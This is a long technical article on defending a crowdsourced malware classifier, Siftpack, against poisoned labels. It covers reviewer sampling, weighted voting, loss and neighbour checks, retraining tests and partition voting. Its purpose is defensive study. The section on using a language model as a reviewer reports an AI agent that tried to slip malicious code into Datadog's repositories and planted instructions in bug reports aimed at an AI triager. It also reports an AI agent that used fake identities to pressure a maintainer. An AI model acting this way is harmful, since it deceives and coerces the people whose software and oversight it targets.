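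PyPI administrators reviewed every report, and almost all the reports were valid. The administrators wanted to keep reviewing them even if volunteers sorted them first, to avoid removing legitimate packages. A proposal in the thread would automatically remove a project once a certain number of reporters with different affiliations had reported it. This would be quick, but somebody with enough Sybil identities could take down a rival's package unless PyPI checked the affiliations. PyPI also couldn't let volunteers remove malware without letting them remove everything else. Siftpack can avoid that problem by letting volunteer reviewers recommend a label but not merge it.

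### What a reviewer can read

Traditional ad blockers use filter lists, which are text rules that name the web addresses or page elements to hide. Volunteers propose new rules, and a malicious one could propose a harmful rule. But Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019) point out in *AdVersarial* that reviewers can easily interpret a rule before they accept it. If a rule would hide every article on a newspaper's site, a reviewer can see that by reading the rule or testing it.

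In its Sentinel project, the ad blocker Adblock Plus instead trained an image classifier on Facebook screenshots that users contributed. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the developers couldn't tell real contributions from malicious ones. They didn't test this, as their experiments concern attacks on classifiers that were already trained, but the argument is sound because the effect of one screenshot depends on all the others in the training set. A reviewer may correctly decide that a screenshot shows an ad and still not know what the classifier will learn from it.

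A reviewer of Siftpack submissions can read a package's code and reject a crude false report, such as a popular library labelled "malicious" without any evidence. But she can't tell from one package how 300 near-copies would move the classifier's decision boundary. A package with a backdoor trigger would probably pass all seven steps if its label were correct.

Grouping near-copies in the staging area helps reviewers. They can judge 300 submissions from one family with a single decision, and they can easily notice when many "safe" labels arrive at once. But if that decision is wrong, all 300 submissions get the wrong label.

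### Ten poisoned submissions in a thousand

Siftpack receives 1,000 submissions in a month, and 10 of them are poisoned. Its reviewers open a random 10 per cent and recognise 80 per cent of the poison they open. They therefore catch each poisoned submission with a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The average number that get through is

10 × (1 − 0.08) = 9.2

and the chance that the reviewers catch none is

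(1 − 0.08)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

More skilful reviewers would hardly change this. Even if they recognised every poisoned submission they opened, nine others would get through on average. Opening half of the submissions would reduce the number to six but would take longer. The experts who checked npm packages for Guo and colleagues needed about 2.2 minutes per package, using scanners that flagged the relevant passages. At that pace, 100 packages take less than four hours. If reviewers spend half an hour reproducing each package's behaviour, 100 packages take 50 hours and all 1,000 take 500.

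Following up on each discovery takes less work. The reviewers have a 57 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten poisoned submissions. If all ten came from the same account or concern the same family, and the reviewers then check everything related, one catch can lead them to the other nine. The average number that get through would fall from 9.2 to 4.3. An attacker can make this harder by using many accounts. Spreading the poison over many families would also make it harder, but would weaken the attack, which relies on concentrating false labels in one place.

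Reviewers can also choose the 100 riskiest-looking submissions instead of picking at random. They might look for new accounts, "safe" labels on packages that several antivirus engines flag, and families with few labels so far. The current model can rank submissions this way automatically. If six of the ten poisoned submissions are among the 100, the reviewers catch 4.8 on average, and the chance of catching none is below one in 10,000.

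An attacker can learn the criteria for risk-based selection, especially in an open project that publishes them. If the attacker uses them to keep all ten submissions out of the 100 selected for review, the reviewers catch none, which is worse than picking at random. Choosing 80 submissions by risk and 20 at random is safer. Even if the attacker avoids the risk criteria completely, there is a 16 per cent chance that the reviewers catch at least one submission that month. If the attacker sends ten every month, the chance rises to 88 per cent over a year. Siftpack can also use the random picks to estimate how many of its labels are wrong overall. It can't use the risky ones for this because they aren't typical.

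### Hiding among honest disagreements

Recent data on agent skills suggest that reviewers would have far too much to read if they started with the items on which automatic scanners disagree. A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user adds to an AI agent to teach it a task.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8 per cent. Of those, 81.9 per cent were flagged by just one scanner, and only 468 by all three.

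Much of this disagreement is reasonable because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal's engines search for known malware in the files, and a second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, examines how much power the instructions give the agent. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 that the registry judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. A language model, not a person, made the registry's judgements, so these numbers don't show which scanner was right.

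Skills by honest authors can also be flagged. The registry marked a skill for controlling Roku television devices as suspicious, although a known maintainer had written it, because it didn't clearly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands.

A contributor who labelled a malicious skill "safe" would easily find a scanner result to support the label. For 98.7 per cent of the flagged skills, at least one scanner raised no flag. Reading all of these disputed skills would take about 1,300 hours at the npm experts' pace.

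Comparing flagged skills with their source projects can leave maintainers with fewer cases to review. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged the same skill, and had a language model compare each skill with the GitHub project it came from. Code that reads passwords, for instance, is less alarming in a password manager. After the comparison, only 15 cases (0.52 per cent) still looked suspicious. Each comparison cost about one US cent or less.

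The 0.52 per cent is the share of flagged skills whose whole project looked suspicious, which may differ from the share that are malicious. A malicious skill in an otherwise ordinary project wouldn't count. Holzbauer and colleagues also gave the model only short extracts, with at most three code files of 100 lines each. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, up to 15 per cent of the projects could still be malicious (at 95 per cent confidence). Attackers can also write documentation that makes their own code look normal. Context is therefore more useful for clearing honest developers than for confirming a stranger's "safe" label.

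### Putting labels to a vote

The score n / (n + k) from the first section works like a vote counted during training. A project can instead hold the vote in the staging area and train on the result. PhishTank, a public list of phishing links, let any registered user submit links and vote on links from others. It hid the count from each user until they had voted, so that early votes wouldn't influence later ones.

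Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, analysed 881,511 votes on PhishTank links from February to September 2007. The site had 3,798 active users, but 25 moderators cast 74 per cent of the votes. Relying on so few people makes the list vulnerable if an attacker corrupts one of the busiest moderators or that moderator stops voting.

PhishTank's voters agreed unanimously on about 97 per cent of the links. Moore and Clayton found 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed, including 39 legitimate websites, among them ebay.com, that voters had called phishing. The original vote had been unanimous in 12 of the 42 cases. The true number of errors may be higher because this counts only the errors that somebody disputed.

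Voting was also slow, taking a median of about 15 hours per link. Staff at a commercial company approved links within seconds, probably because the person who entered a link also approved it. A 15-hour delay is serious for a blocklist, but it would matter little for Siftpack, which retrains once a month.

Duplicate submissions created unnecessary work for voters. About 60 per cent of submissions concerned 3,260 domains, all belonging to one criminal gang that sent each victim a slightly different link. Users voted 550,851 times on these submissions. In one case they judged a link harmless, although they had correctly identified five others on the same domain as malicious. Grouping the links would have prevented this mistake and saved more than half of all votes.

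Moore and Clayton also looked for users who made mistakes together. They picked out 161 users who had mostly voted on disputed links and counted how often two of them had voted on the same link. This happened 413 times, compared with about five expected by chance. They thought these users were more likely to be honest people making the same mistakes than to be colluding. Part of the gap also comes from how they chose the group. Only about 3 per cent of links were disputed, so people who mostly vote on those links will often vote on the same one by chance. When the formula for chance overlaps is applied to the disputed links alone, it gives between about 40 and 155. The remaining excess is much smaller than the original gap, and it would be weak evidence against any particular user.

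The obvious protections against vote rigging work poorly on PhishTank, according to Moore and Clayton:

- A limit on votes per user would mainly restrict the moderators, and an attacker could get around it with Sybil identities.
- A minimum number of correct votes is easy to reach. Since 97 per cent of submissions really were phishing, someone who voted "phishing" every time would be right 97 per cent of the time. The same person would pass the 5 per cent error limit from the previous section.
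- A ban on everyone with more than 5 per cent invalid submissions would have excluded 44 per cent of submitters, though only 5 per cent of the valid links.

Moore and Clayton describe vote rigging as a possibility and don't report an actual case. They recommend making decisions hard to guess, which Siftpack could do by mixing known safe packages into each reviewer's queue. They also recommend that PhishTank temporarily count only moderators' votes if it suspects an attack.

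Crowds can find things that automated tools miss. *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* (Chia and Knapskog, 2012) studied Web of Trust, where users rated websites. A few users made many of the contributions, but together the users identified bad domains more comprehensively than three automated services.

### Giving reliable voters more weight

A simple majority vote gives a careless voter as much influence as an expert. In Moore and Clayton's data, voters rejected 44 per cent of the links from people who submitted only once, but 1.2 per cent of those from the most active submitters. PhishTank's developers said they gave more weight to accurate users. *PhishChain* (2022), a prototype blocklist, starts weighting votes by reliability once a link has received three.

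The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance who is reliable. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe a common method that estimates the voters' reliability and the correct answers together. Write xᵢᵤ for the vote of contributor u on item i, and wᵤ for that contributor's weight. The method starts with equal weights and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

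xᵢ = Σ wᵤ xᵢᵤ / Σ wᵤ

wᵤ = ln (D / Dᵤ)

The first step sets each item's result xᵢ to the weighted average of its votes. The second step calculates Dᵤ, the sum of the squared differences between contributor u's votes and the results, and D, the total of Dᵤ for all contributors. Contributors who usually agree with the results get more weight.

An attacker can exploit this by agreeing with everyone on easy cases. Say seven accounts have each voted on 100 packages, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "safe". Five belong to honest people, who also took on difficult packages and have a Dᵤ of 5 each. The other two belong to an attacker, who voted only on obvious ones and has a Dᵤ of 1 on each account. D is then 27, so each honest person has a weight of ln(27/5) = 1.69 and each attacking account has ln(27) = 3.30. Now three honest people vote "malicious" on a new package, and the attacker votes "safe"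 twice. The weighted result is

(3 × 1.69) / (3 × 1.69 + 2 × 3.30) ≈ 0.43

The package passes as safe, although a simple majority would have called it malicious. The formula also adds up a contributor's disagreements without dividing by the number of votes they cast, so accounts with very few votes tend to get high weights. A project that uses the formula should divide by that number, or newcomers will count for more than experienced reviewers.

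Fang and colleagues tested attacks on data in which 38 people had rated the emotional tone of 700 texts from −100 to 100. When 10 per cent of the raters were malicious, the average error rose to 93.69. The paper defines error as a squared distance, so the typical shift may have been closer to ten points. Ratings on a scale also behave differently from "safe" and "malicious" labels.

Two proposed defences both substantially reduced the error. One removes raters whose influence on the results looks suspicious. The other splits each item's raters into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group and takes the median of those averages, so an attacker has to control the result in at least half of the groups. Neither helps much with a new malware family that has three honest reports, because the votes are too few to form useful groups and the attacker can easily supply most of them.

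### Letting a language model read everything

A language model could read all 1,000 of Siftpack's submissions. If it flagged half of the poisoned ones and 5 per cent of the rest, the reviewers would open about 55 submissions. If they still recognised 80 per cent of the poisoned submissions they opened, they would catch four of the ten, compared with 0.8 under random selection. These rates are invented, and an attacker could lower them by testing submissions on the same model beforehand.

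Datadog, a monitoring company, uses such a system on nearly 10,000 proposed code changes a week. The model flags changes that look malicious, and security staff decide what to do. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how the system caught two attempts by an AI agent to insert malicious code on 27 February 2026. The first alert came about half a minute after the agent submitted the change. Datadog sells security software, and the article doesn't report how often the system misses attacks or raises false alarms.

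The alert still came too late to stop the code from running. An automatic process had already tried to run the agent's command 17 seconds after the submission, but failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded, and the agent used it to add a harmless change to a side branch. Other restrictions kept the agent away from the main code. A staging area that automatically runs submitted packages needs the same restrictions, or an attacker could use the staging area to reach the training set directly.

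Attackers can also target the AI reviewer. The same agent posted two bug reports containing instructions for a language model that Datadog uses to sort such reports. The model did not follow them, but Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 21.7 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models from early 2026. They advise developers to give the model as few tools as possible and to treat its output as untrusted. By that advice, Siftpack should let the model move submissions up the queue but never approve them.

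Human reviewers also face pressure. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused.

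## Can the current model tell which new samples are wrong?

The current model can identify only some of the wrong samples. If it already classifies a kind of item correctly, a false label on such an item will conflict with its prediction. But a correct report of a new attack also conflicts with its prediction, and a false label that matches one of the model's own errors causes no conflict. A conflict therefore justifies having a reviewer check the submission, but not deleting it.

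In this setting, adversarial validation means running each submission through the current model and holding back those whose label conflicts with the model's prediction. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means training a separate classifier to tell two datasets apart. *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (2020), a paper from Uber, uses such a classifier to detect changes between training data and later data. According to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), an area under the ROC curve near 0.5 means the two datasets look alike, and one near 1 means they differ greatly. Siftpack could use this method to compare this month's submissions with last year's. A high value would show that the submissions had changed, but either a new malware campaign or a large number of poisoned samples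 could be the cause.

### Checking the loss and the neighbours

The simplest check on a single label uses its loss, the penalty from the training formula. If the current model gives a package the score s, the loss is −ln s for the label "malicious" and −ln(1 − s) for "safe". At a score of 0.95, "malicious" has a loss of 0.05 and "safe" has a loss of 3.00. Siftpack could hold back every submission with a loss above 2, which means the model gives the submitted label a probability below 13.5 per cent.

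The loss should come from a model that hasn't trained on the labels it is checking. Dey and Islam, who flipped 3 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, also measured the loss with a network that had already learned the flipped labels. Using that loss to catch 90 per cent of the flips among the 50,000 pictures meant deleting 14,382 correctly labelled ones when the attack relabelled trucks as deer, and 29,393 when it relabelled dogs as cats.

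Another check compares each label with those of similar samples. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, use it to correct labels automatically:

1. For each training sample, find the k samples with the most similar features.
2. Find the most common label among those neighbours, and the share of neighbours that have it.
3. If the share is at least η, a number between 0.5 and 1, give the sample that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

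They tested this on tumour measurements, handwritten ones and sevens, and spam emails, training a linear classifier on 100 samples each time. An attacker who flipped the most damaging 20 per cent of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. With the neighbour check, the error on the tumour and spam data stayed close to what it was without an attack, and the error on the digits was slightly higher. The check made the classifier slightly worse when there was no attack. To choose k, the defender needs a trusted set, meaning samples whose labels the maintainers have verified and contributors can't change.

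The flips in that experiment stood out because the attacker relabelled existing samples, many of them deep inside the other class. An attacker who adds near-copies can outnumber the correctly labelled neighbours. In the earlier example, a family had 200 correct "malicious" labels and 300 false "safe" ones. If the copies are evenly mixed and the check uses 11 neighbours with η = 0.5, it would change about three quarters of the correct labels to "safe". Siftpack can avoid this by comparing new submissions only with samples it accepted in earlier months, and by sending disagreements to a reviewer instead of changing the labels. The 300 copies could then not support one another's labels until Siftpack had accepted some of them.

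In *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems* (2020), Taheri, Javidan and colleagues argue that the neighbour check also fails where malware and safe software have similar features. For Android malware, they propose keeping only the labels most likely to be correct and using neural networks and other methods to predict the rest. They report up to 19 per cent better accuracy than the best earlier method. However, such a method could ignore the few correct labels for a new malware family, because they may look unlikely to be correct.

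### Confident Learning

A fixed cut-off on the loss treats both classes alike, even if the model is much surer about one of them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set a separate cut-off for each class. They split the data into parts and have a model predict each part after training on the others, so that no sample influences its own prediction. For each class j, the cut-off is the average probability that the model gives to j among the samples labelled j:

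tⱼ = average of p(j | x) over all samples x labelled j

A sample not labelled j counts as a likely error if its p(j | x) is at least tⱼ. If several classes qualify, the method picks the one with the highest probability. It then tabulates the likely errors for each pair of classes, which also shows which classes people tend to confuse.

Suppose packages labelled "malicious" in Siftpack's data have an average score of 0.85, and those labelled "safe" average 0.05. A "safe" label is suspicious if the package scores at least 0.85, and a "malicious" label is suspicious if it scores 0.05 or less. A package labelled "safe" that scores 0.7 passes this check, even though its score is above Siftpack's threshold of 0.6 for a "malicious" verdict.

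Confident Learning is good at finding some kinds of honest error. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had the label "projectile". But the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. That could be roughly true of careless volunteers, but it isn't true of an attacker who puts 300 false labels on one family. If the model learns a score of 0.4 for that family, neither the 300 falsely labelled samples nor the 200 correctly labelled ones reach the cut-offs above, so the method flags none of them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that even without an attacker, the errors the method picked out in CIFAR-10 didn't match the ones people recognised.

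### Retraining with and without a submission

The other checks look for labels that seem wrong. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) instead measures whether a submission makes the classifier worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed it as a defence against their own attack of 2008. For a submission q, they calculate

impact(q) = average of [ C(T + q) − C(T) ]

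where T is a small training set and C is the number of validation messages that the filter classifies correctly after training. They reject q if the impact is clearly negative.

The experiment used a training set T of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, and averaged the results over five random draws of both. Adding any one message from the availability attack to T reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those numbers caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

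RONI failed against targeted attacks in the same study. A message designed to block one future email does little damage to other emails, so testing on the validation set does not detect it. One message also had an unusually large effect in this experiment because it was added to only 20 others. In Siftpack's training set of 20,000, most single labels would have no measurable effect. To hide a family with 200 correct labels at a threshold of 0.6, an attacker needs 134 false labels, and adding any one of them alone does not change the verdict.

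Siftpack could test all submissions about one family as a group if the trusted set contains that family. This would also save time. Five trials for each of 1,000 submissions take 5,000 trainings, not counting the baseline models, or about three and a half days at one minute per training. Testing 100 groups instead would take a little over eight hours. Paudice and colleagues say methods of this kind scale poorly, and mention a faster alternative that estimates a sample's effect mathematically without retraining.

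### New attacks trigger the same alarm

Suppose a larger project receives 10,000 submissions in a month. They include 100 poisoned samples and 200 correctly labelled samples of new attacks that the current model misses. The other 9,700 are ordinary. The project holds back every submission whose label strongly conflicts with the model's verdict:

| Kind of submission | Received | Flagged | Share of all flags (%) |
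|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 90 | 25 |
| New attacks, correctly labelled | 200 | 180 | 49 |
| Ordinary | 9,700 | 97 | 26 |
| Total | 10,000 | 367 | 100 |

The check catches 90 per cent of the poison and flags only 1 per cent of the ordinary submissions, but only a quarter of the flagged samples are poison. If the project deleted everything flagged, it would also lose 90 per cent of the new attacks. The next model would probably still miss those attacks, and the check would flag reports of them again a month later, so a malware author could stay undetected without sending any poison.

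The figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. If the model scores two packages at 0.1 and both are labelled "malicious", the two labels have the same loss even if one is correct and the other is false, so no cut-off on the loss can separate them. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as the package's behaviour on an isolated machine.

Flagged submissions should therefore go to the staging area's reviewers. If they recognise 80 per cent of the poisoned samples they open, as in the earlier example, they catch 72 of the 100, and the project can keep all 180 new attacks. Opening 367 submissions at random would turn up about four poisoned ones. Reviewing the 367 flagged submissions would take about 13 hours at the npm experts' pace, but 184 hours at half an hour each. Three volunteers can't spend 184 hours on this, so at that pace they would still have to set priorities.

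The direction of the conflict between label and verdict helps separate some poison from new attacks. All the new attacks have the label "malicious" and the verdict "safe". If the attacker is trying to hide known malware, the poison has the label "safe" and the verdict "malicious", so reviewers can check that group separately. If ordinary flags are split evenly between the two directions, about 65 per cent of that group would be poison. Defamation is harder to find because it falls in the same group as the new attacks, where only about 28 per cent would be poison.

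### Malware that the model already misses

The check can also fail in the opposite way, by holding back a correct label and accepting a false one. Suppose a new password stealer scores 0.1 on Siftpack's current model. The correct "malicious" label has a loss of 2.30, so a cut-off of 2 holds it back, while a false "safe" label has a loss of 0.11 and passes.

This favours an attacker who submits the first labels for their own malware. In the example with 10,000 submissions, the check missed ten poisoned samples. If all ten were "safe" labels on one new family, the family's score under the formula n / (n + k) would stay below 0.6 until the training set held 15 correct labels. The check flags those correct labels, so they would have to pass review before entering the training set.

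If the model has never seen anything like an item, a match between its verdict and the label means little, so Siftpack could also send unfamiliar submissions to a reviewer, whatever their label. Security researchers have tools called drift detectors for finding such submissions. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* attacks two of these detectors.

One of them, CADE, trains a neural network that compresses each file into a few numbers, placing files of the same class close together. It then measures the distance from a new file to the centre of each class, and treats the file as drifting if it is far from every centre.

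The other, Transcendent, calculates a value pᵢ for each class i, which is the share of that class's training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. If the model's verdict is class i, the file's score is

pᵢ × (1 − the highest p among the other classes)

and the files with the lowest scores go to a human first. A file with a p of 0.40 for "safe" and 0.05 for "malicious" gets 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. One with 0.02 and 0.01 gets about 0.02, so a reviewer would see it much sooner, although the verdict is "safe" for both.

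In most of the experiments, the defender inspected the 500 most unusual files in a month's collection, which held 6,212 files in one of the two cases. The attackers added correctly labelled files containing a backdoor trigger to the training data. To succeed, their malware then had to be classified as safe and stay out of those 500. Against CADE, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. According to the paper, this happened because the network had to represent many different poisoned files accurately, ran out of room near the centre of the safe class, and placed them further from it.

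In these experiments, Transcendent measured how far a file was from the decision boundary, so a heavily altered file deep on the safe side could count as typical even if it resembled no safe program. Distance from known examples is a more useful measure for Siftpack. However, the experiments used only correct labels, so they don't show how many false "safe" labels a drift detector would send to review. A malicious package that closely resembles ordinary software could still pass both checks.

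### Features that false labels can't alter

Neighbour checks depend on how a project measures similarity. Many defences for neural networks use features that the network learned during training. Dey and Islam ran the same check on different features and showed that this is a problem if the network learned its features from the false labels.

They compared the checks by AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The suspicion score was the share of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label.

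When the attack relabelled dogs as cats, the check had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned network's features. It reached 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, and 0.995 on features from a network with the same design as the poisoned one but trained on correct labels. A real defender wouldn't have those correct labels, but the result confirms that the flipped labels caused the low score. As the poisoned network learned to call certain dogs "cat", it moved them close to the real cats, so their neighbours' labels matched the false label.

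Dey and Islam then used the DINOv2 features to remove the most suspicious pictures, and retrained. The table compares three checks, each of which removed 2,981 pictures in the attack on trucks and 2,728 in the attack on dogs. The class-average check flags a picture that resembles the average of another class more than the average of its own.

| Check | Trucks into deer: attack success after retraining (%) | Dogs into cats: AUROC | Dogs into cats: attack success after retraining (%) |
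|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | – | 94.7 |
| Neighbours | 8.6 | 0.967 | 53.6 |
| Confident Learning | 51.3 | 0.959 | 67.3 |
| Class average | 0.2 | 0.951 | 25.7 |

For the dogs, the check with the lowest AUROC gave the best protection. AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 pictures, but the defender removes only the top few thousand. Even at an AUROC of 0.967, a flipped picture has on average about 1,600 of the 48,500 correct pictures ranked above it. Only 1,500 pictures were flipped, so correct pictures can fill much of the removal list. Maintainers should judge a filter by how well the retrained model performs, not by the filter's detection score.

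The attack survived best between similar classes. Dey and Islam counted how many pictures an attacker could relabel without the new label conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours. They found 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats, 82 cats as dogs, 72 cars as trucks, and no trucks as deer. In each of the three cases with similar classes, about a quarter of the attack remained after the class-average check. The truck-to-deer attack was the only one they tested with a count of zero, so it is weak evidence that this count predicts success in general.

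An attacker who knows about the class-average check can avoid it, but the attack becomes less effective. When Dey and Islam chose label flips specifically to pass the check, it found only 1.4 per cent of them in the dog attack. Removing 5 per cent of the data then lowered attack success by only four or five points. However, success after removal was between 14 and 24 per cent in these tests, compared with 94.7 per cent for the unrestricted attack without any defence, because the attacker had to give up the most effective flips. An attacker who also redesigned the rest of the attack might lose less, since this one only chose which pictures to relabel.

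A script calculates Siftpack's 132 features directly from the code, so no contributor's label can change them. That removes the problem behind the 0.546, but it doesn't guarantee a result near 0.967, because DINOv2 had learned from web pictures much like those in CIFAR-10, and nobody knows whether Siftpack's features separate malicious from safe packages as well. Also, the attacker in this study couldn't add pictures, and so couldn't supply the neighbours as Lan and colleagues did with TikTok.

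### Poison designed to pass the filters

Many filters rest on the idea that poison must look unusual to have any effect. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks that get around this. They considered five filters, which remove samples that

- lie far from the average of their class,
- lie far from that average along the line between the two classes,
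- have a high loss,
- don't fit the main patterns in the data, or
- lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter gives a sample x with label y an anomaly score a(x, y) and removes it if the score reaches a limit τ. The attacker's task is then to

maximise the test error, subject to a(x, y) < τ for every poisoned sample

Solving this exactly would take far too long, so the team developed three faster approximations. The team also placed the poisoned samples close together. A filter that measures the distance from a sample to its neighbours will treat a sample with several near-copies as normal, even if the whole cluster is far from everything else.

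Despite the filters, the attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews, with only 3 per cent poisoned data. Older attacks that didn't take the filters into account failed. A filter that stops existing attacks may therefore not stop an attacker who knows how it works.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) draws the same conclusion about filters that assume poison lies far from clean data. In malware experiments, six existing defences barely reduced the success of Bi-Iocane, the attack on Windows detectors.

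Koh and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the training data, the training method and the test set. In an open project like Siftpack, malware authors would lack only the test set, but they would also have to turn the calculated features into working packages.

The clusters also make these attacks easier to spot. Koh and colleagues prove that, for common two-class linear models, copies of two different samples can be as effective as many varied ones. But hundreds of near-copies would stand out in a staging area that groups submissions by similarity. Koh and colleagues did not model human review, and they note that poisoned samples that pass every filter may still look odd to an expert.

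### Poisoning a little each month

The current model changes with every release, so an attacker who waits can change the standard later submissions have to meet. Suppose the attacker prepares five variants of a program, from a barely suspicious one to a working password stealer. Siftpack's current model has a threshold of 0.6 and scores them 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

In the first month, the attacker submits copies of the mildest variant labelled "safe". The model's verdict at 0.55 is also "safe", so there is no conflict. If training on this batch lowers the scores of the other four variants by 0.1 each, the second variant now scores 0.55, and the attacker submits it next. If each batch has the same effect, the password stealer scores 0.55 after four months, without any label having conflicted with the model's verdict.

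Real scores wouldn't fall so neatly, and honest reports about similar packages would push them back up. But accepted poison makes later poison look more normal. Dey and Islam note that flipped labels in the same region start to shield one another, so an attacker can hide more flips than their count suggests.

Siftpack could also compare submissions with an older model that it no longer updates. In the example, the original model's verdict would conflict with the second batch, because it still scores that variant 0.65. However, because of concept drift, a year-old model's verdicts would also conflict with about twice as many correct malware reports as a new model's, judging by Gao and colleagues' figures for XGBoost. Reviewers would have to open all of those reports. An old model also gives no protection if somebody has already poisoned it.

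### Testing the new model before release

After retraining, maintainers can check for poison once more by running the new and current models on the trusted set and comparing their results for each malware family. If the current model detects 19 of 20 samples from a family and the new one detects only four, Siftpack should stop the release, even if overall accuracy has barely changed.

Small samples make some false alarms unavoidable. Suppose the trusted set has 100 families with 20 samples each, and a healthy model catches 95 per cent of each family. If Siftpack blocks a release whenever the model misses at least six samples from any family, it will wrongly block about one release in 30. With monthly releases, that is less than one every two years. The same rule would detect a fall to 50 per cent in a single family about 98 per cent of the time. A stricter rule that allows only three misses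 per family would raise a false alarm in most months, because at least one of the 100 families would usually exceed the limit by chance.

The trusted set should include genuine copies of widely used packages to guard against defamation. For example, testing the new model on the genuine TikTok app would have revealed Lan and colleagues' attack wherever it succeeded. A small developer's package is less likely to be in the set, so this test is less likely to catch an attack on it.

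When a test fails, Siftpack can search for the cause by leaving out half of the new submissions and retraining. If the family's recall recovers, the cause is in the half it left out. Six rounds of this can narrow 64 groups of submissions down to one, if a single group caused the damage.

The trusted set is only useful for families it contains, so it has to grow. Reviewers can add new attacks they have confirmed, including those the loss check flagged. They should keep the test samples out of training, since a model can memorise a few examples and still miss the rest of the family. They should also keep some of the set private, because an attacker who has all of it can try out attacks against it beforehand.

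A backdoor would still pass, because the trusted set contains no sample with a trigger that the maintainers don't know about.

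## Can training limit what one contributor can do?

Yes, but the limits apply to samples or accounts rather than people, and they also restrict what honest contributors can teach the classifier. To limit the effect of poison that has passed every check, maintainers can cap the weight of each account, or train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Voting comes with a mathematical guarantee, but except on the simplest data, it covers only a few added samples, so maintainers also need a way to remove poison after a release.

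### Caps on accounts and near-copies

In ordinary training every sample counts equally, so an account gains influence by sending more. Siftpack could instead multiply each sample's penalty in the training formula by a weight. If an account has sent m samples from one family and the cap is c, each sample gets the weight

w = min(1, c / m)

so together they never count for more than c. In the region formula n / (n + k), n and k then become sums of weights. Discarding everything above the cap would give the same sums, but the classifier would lose variants it could learn from.

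Capping how much each account's labels count can make an attack harder for someone with one account but easier for someone with many. Suppose a family has 200 correct "malicious" labels, 150 from one reporter and five each from ten other people. Without a cap, an attacker can hide the family from a classifier with a threshold of 0.6 by sending 134 false labels from one account. With a cap of ten per account, the main reporter's labels count as ten, so the correct labels total only 60. The attacker now needs five accounts but only 41 false labels.

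Capping the total number of files each account can send helps against poison spread over many families. With a cap of 100 files, an attacker would need 60 accounts to send the 6,000 altered safe files in Severi and colleagues' backdoor.

Caps on groups of near-copies need more care. If Siftpack scales down all of a family's labels by the same factor, the ratio of correct to false labels and the score stay the same. If it caps each label separately at ten, the 200 correct labels count for ten, and seven false ones are enough to hide the family. When a group contains both labels, it is better to hold the group back from training until a reviewer has settled on one label.

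A group cap is more useful when all the near-copies have the same false label and only less similar samples contradict them. Yang and colleagues suggest finding such groups by comparing file structure or fuzzy hashes, which are similar for similar files. A cap of five copies would have weakened their attack but not stopped it, because the attack still worked more than half the time with five copies per target.

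### A vote among fifty models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit each sample's effect by showing it to only one of many models:

1. Calculate a number from the content of each sample and divide it by k. The remainder determines which of k parts the sample goes into. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Train one model on each part, with the samples in a fixed order and with fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
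3. Have all k models classify a new item, and return the verdict with the most votes.

A sample's place depends only on its own content, so adding one can't move any others. It changes one part, one model and at most one vote. If the winning verdict has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the verdict stays the same after the addition or removal of any

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2

samples, rounded down, where t is 1 if ties go to the runner-up and 0 if they don't. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

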